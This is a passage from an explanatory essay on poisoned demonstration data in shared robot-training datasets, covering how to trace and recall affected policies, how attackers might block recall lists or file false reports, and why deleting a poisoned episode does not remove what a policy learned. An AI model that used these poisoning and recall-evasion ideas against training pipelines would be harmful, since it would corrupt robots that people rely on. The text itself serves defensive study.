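- a way to notify the owners of robots that use any of these policies

The number of affected policies can grow quickly. If three developers each train a policy on Clara's dataset, and 20 owners adapt each one, a single episode may affect 63 policies.

Software packages already list the other packages they need, which makes this kind of search easier. The company FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed the compromised versions. This shows which packages were at risk, but to find out which users had installed those versions, investigators need a record of the exact files on each computer. Robot developers would similarly need to record each dataset's full commit hash.

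Copies of a malicious upload can also remain after the original is removed. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* reports more than 4,500 malicious packages on mirrors, which are sites that copy PyPI's contents. Similarly, removing a dataset from the Hub would leave any copies on developers' computers or inside merged datasets.

A public list of which robots use which policy would help attackers choose targets. Robots could instead download a signed list of recalled policies and compare it with their own software. An attacker might block that download, so a robot could refuse to run shared policies unless it had received a new list within the past day. A robot with a broken internet connection would then stop working after a day, which might be unacceptable in a hospital.

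Manipulators could also abuse the ability to recall data by sending false reports to get a competitor's datasets removed. The vehicle designers likewise identified mass revocation of honest cars as a possible attack. Suspending datasets temporarily on the basis of trusted reports, and removing them permanently only after human review, would limit the damage.

### Removing what a policy has learned

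Deleting an episode does not change a policy that has already learned from it. The policy's weights are the combined result of many training steps, each starting from the weights the last one produced.

Suppose a policy is a single number, the position at which to place a cup. Each training step moves this number halfway to the demonstrated position. It starts at the correct value of 0.8 metres. A poisoned demonstration at 0.2 metres moves it to 0.5, and two honest ones at 0.8 metres then move it to 0.65 and 0.725. Deleting the poisoned file afterwards leaves it at 0.725.

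The developer might try to reverse the poisoned step, which had lowered the number by 0.3, by adding 0.3 to the current value. The result, 1.025 metres, is further from the correct position than the current value because the honest demonstrations had already corrected most of the error. Those demonstrations would also have had a different effect if the poisoned step had never happened. In a real policy, millions of weights interact in this way over thousands of steps.

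The most reliable remedy is to retrain the policy without the poisoned episode. If the developer saved checkpoints and recorded which episodes went into each step, training can restart from the last checkpoint before that episode first appeared. This saves little training time if the episode appeared early. Anyone who adapted the original policy would have to repeat their own training, starting from the clean version.

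Using separate policies that vote reduces the retraining needed to remove a manipulator's data. If 50 policies each learned from a different group of contributors, the developer has to retrain only the policy whose group included the manipulator. Meanwhile, the other 49 can keep voting, provided the developer can accept a smaller margin against other manipulators.
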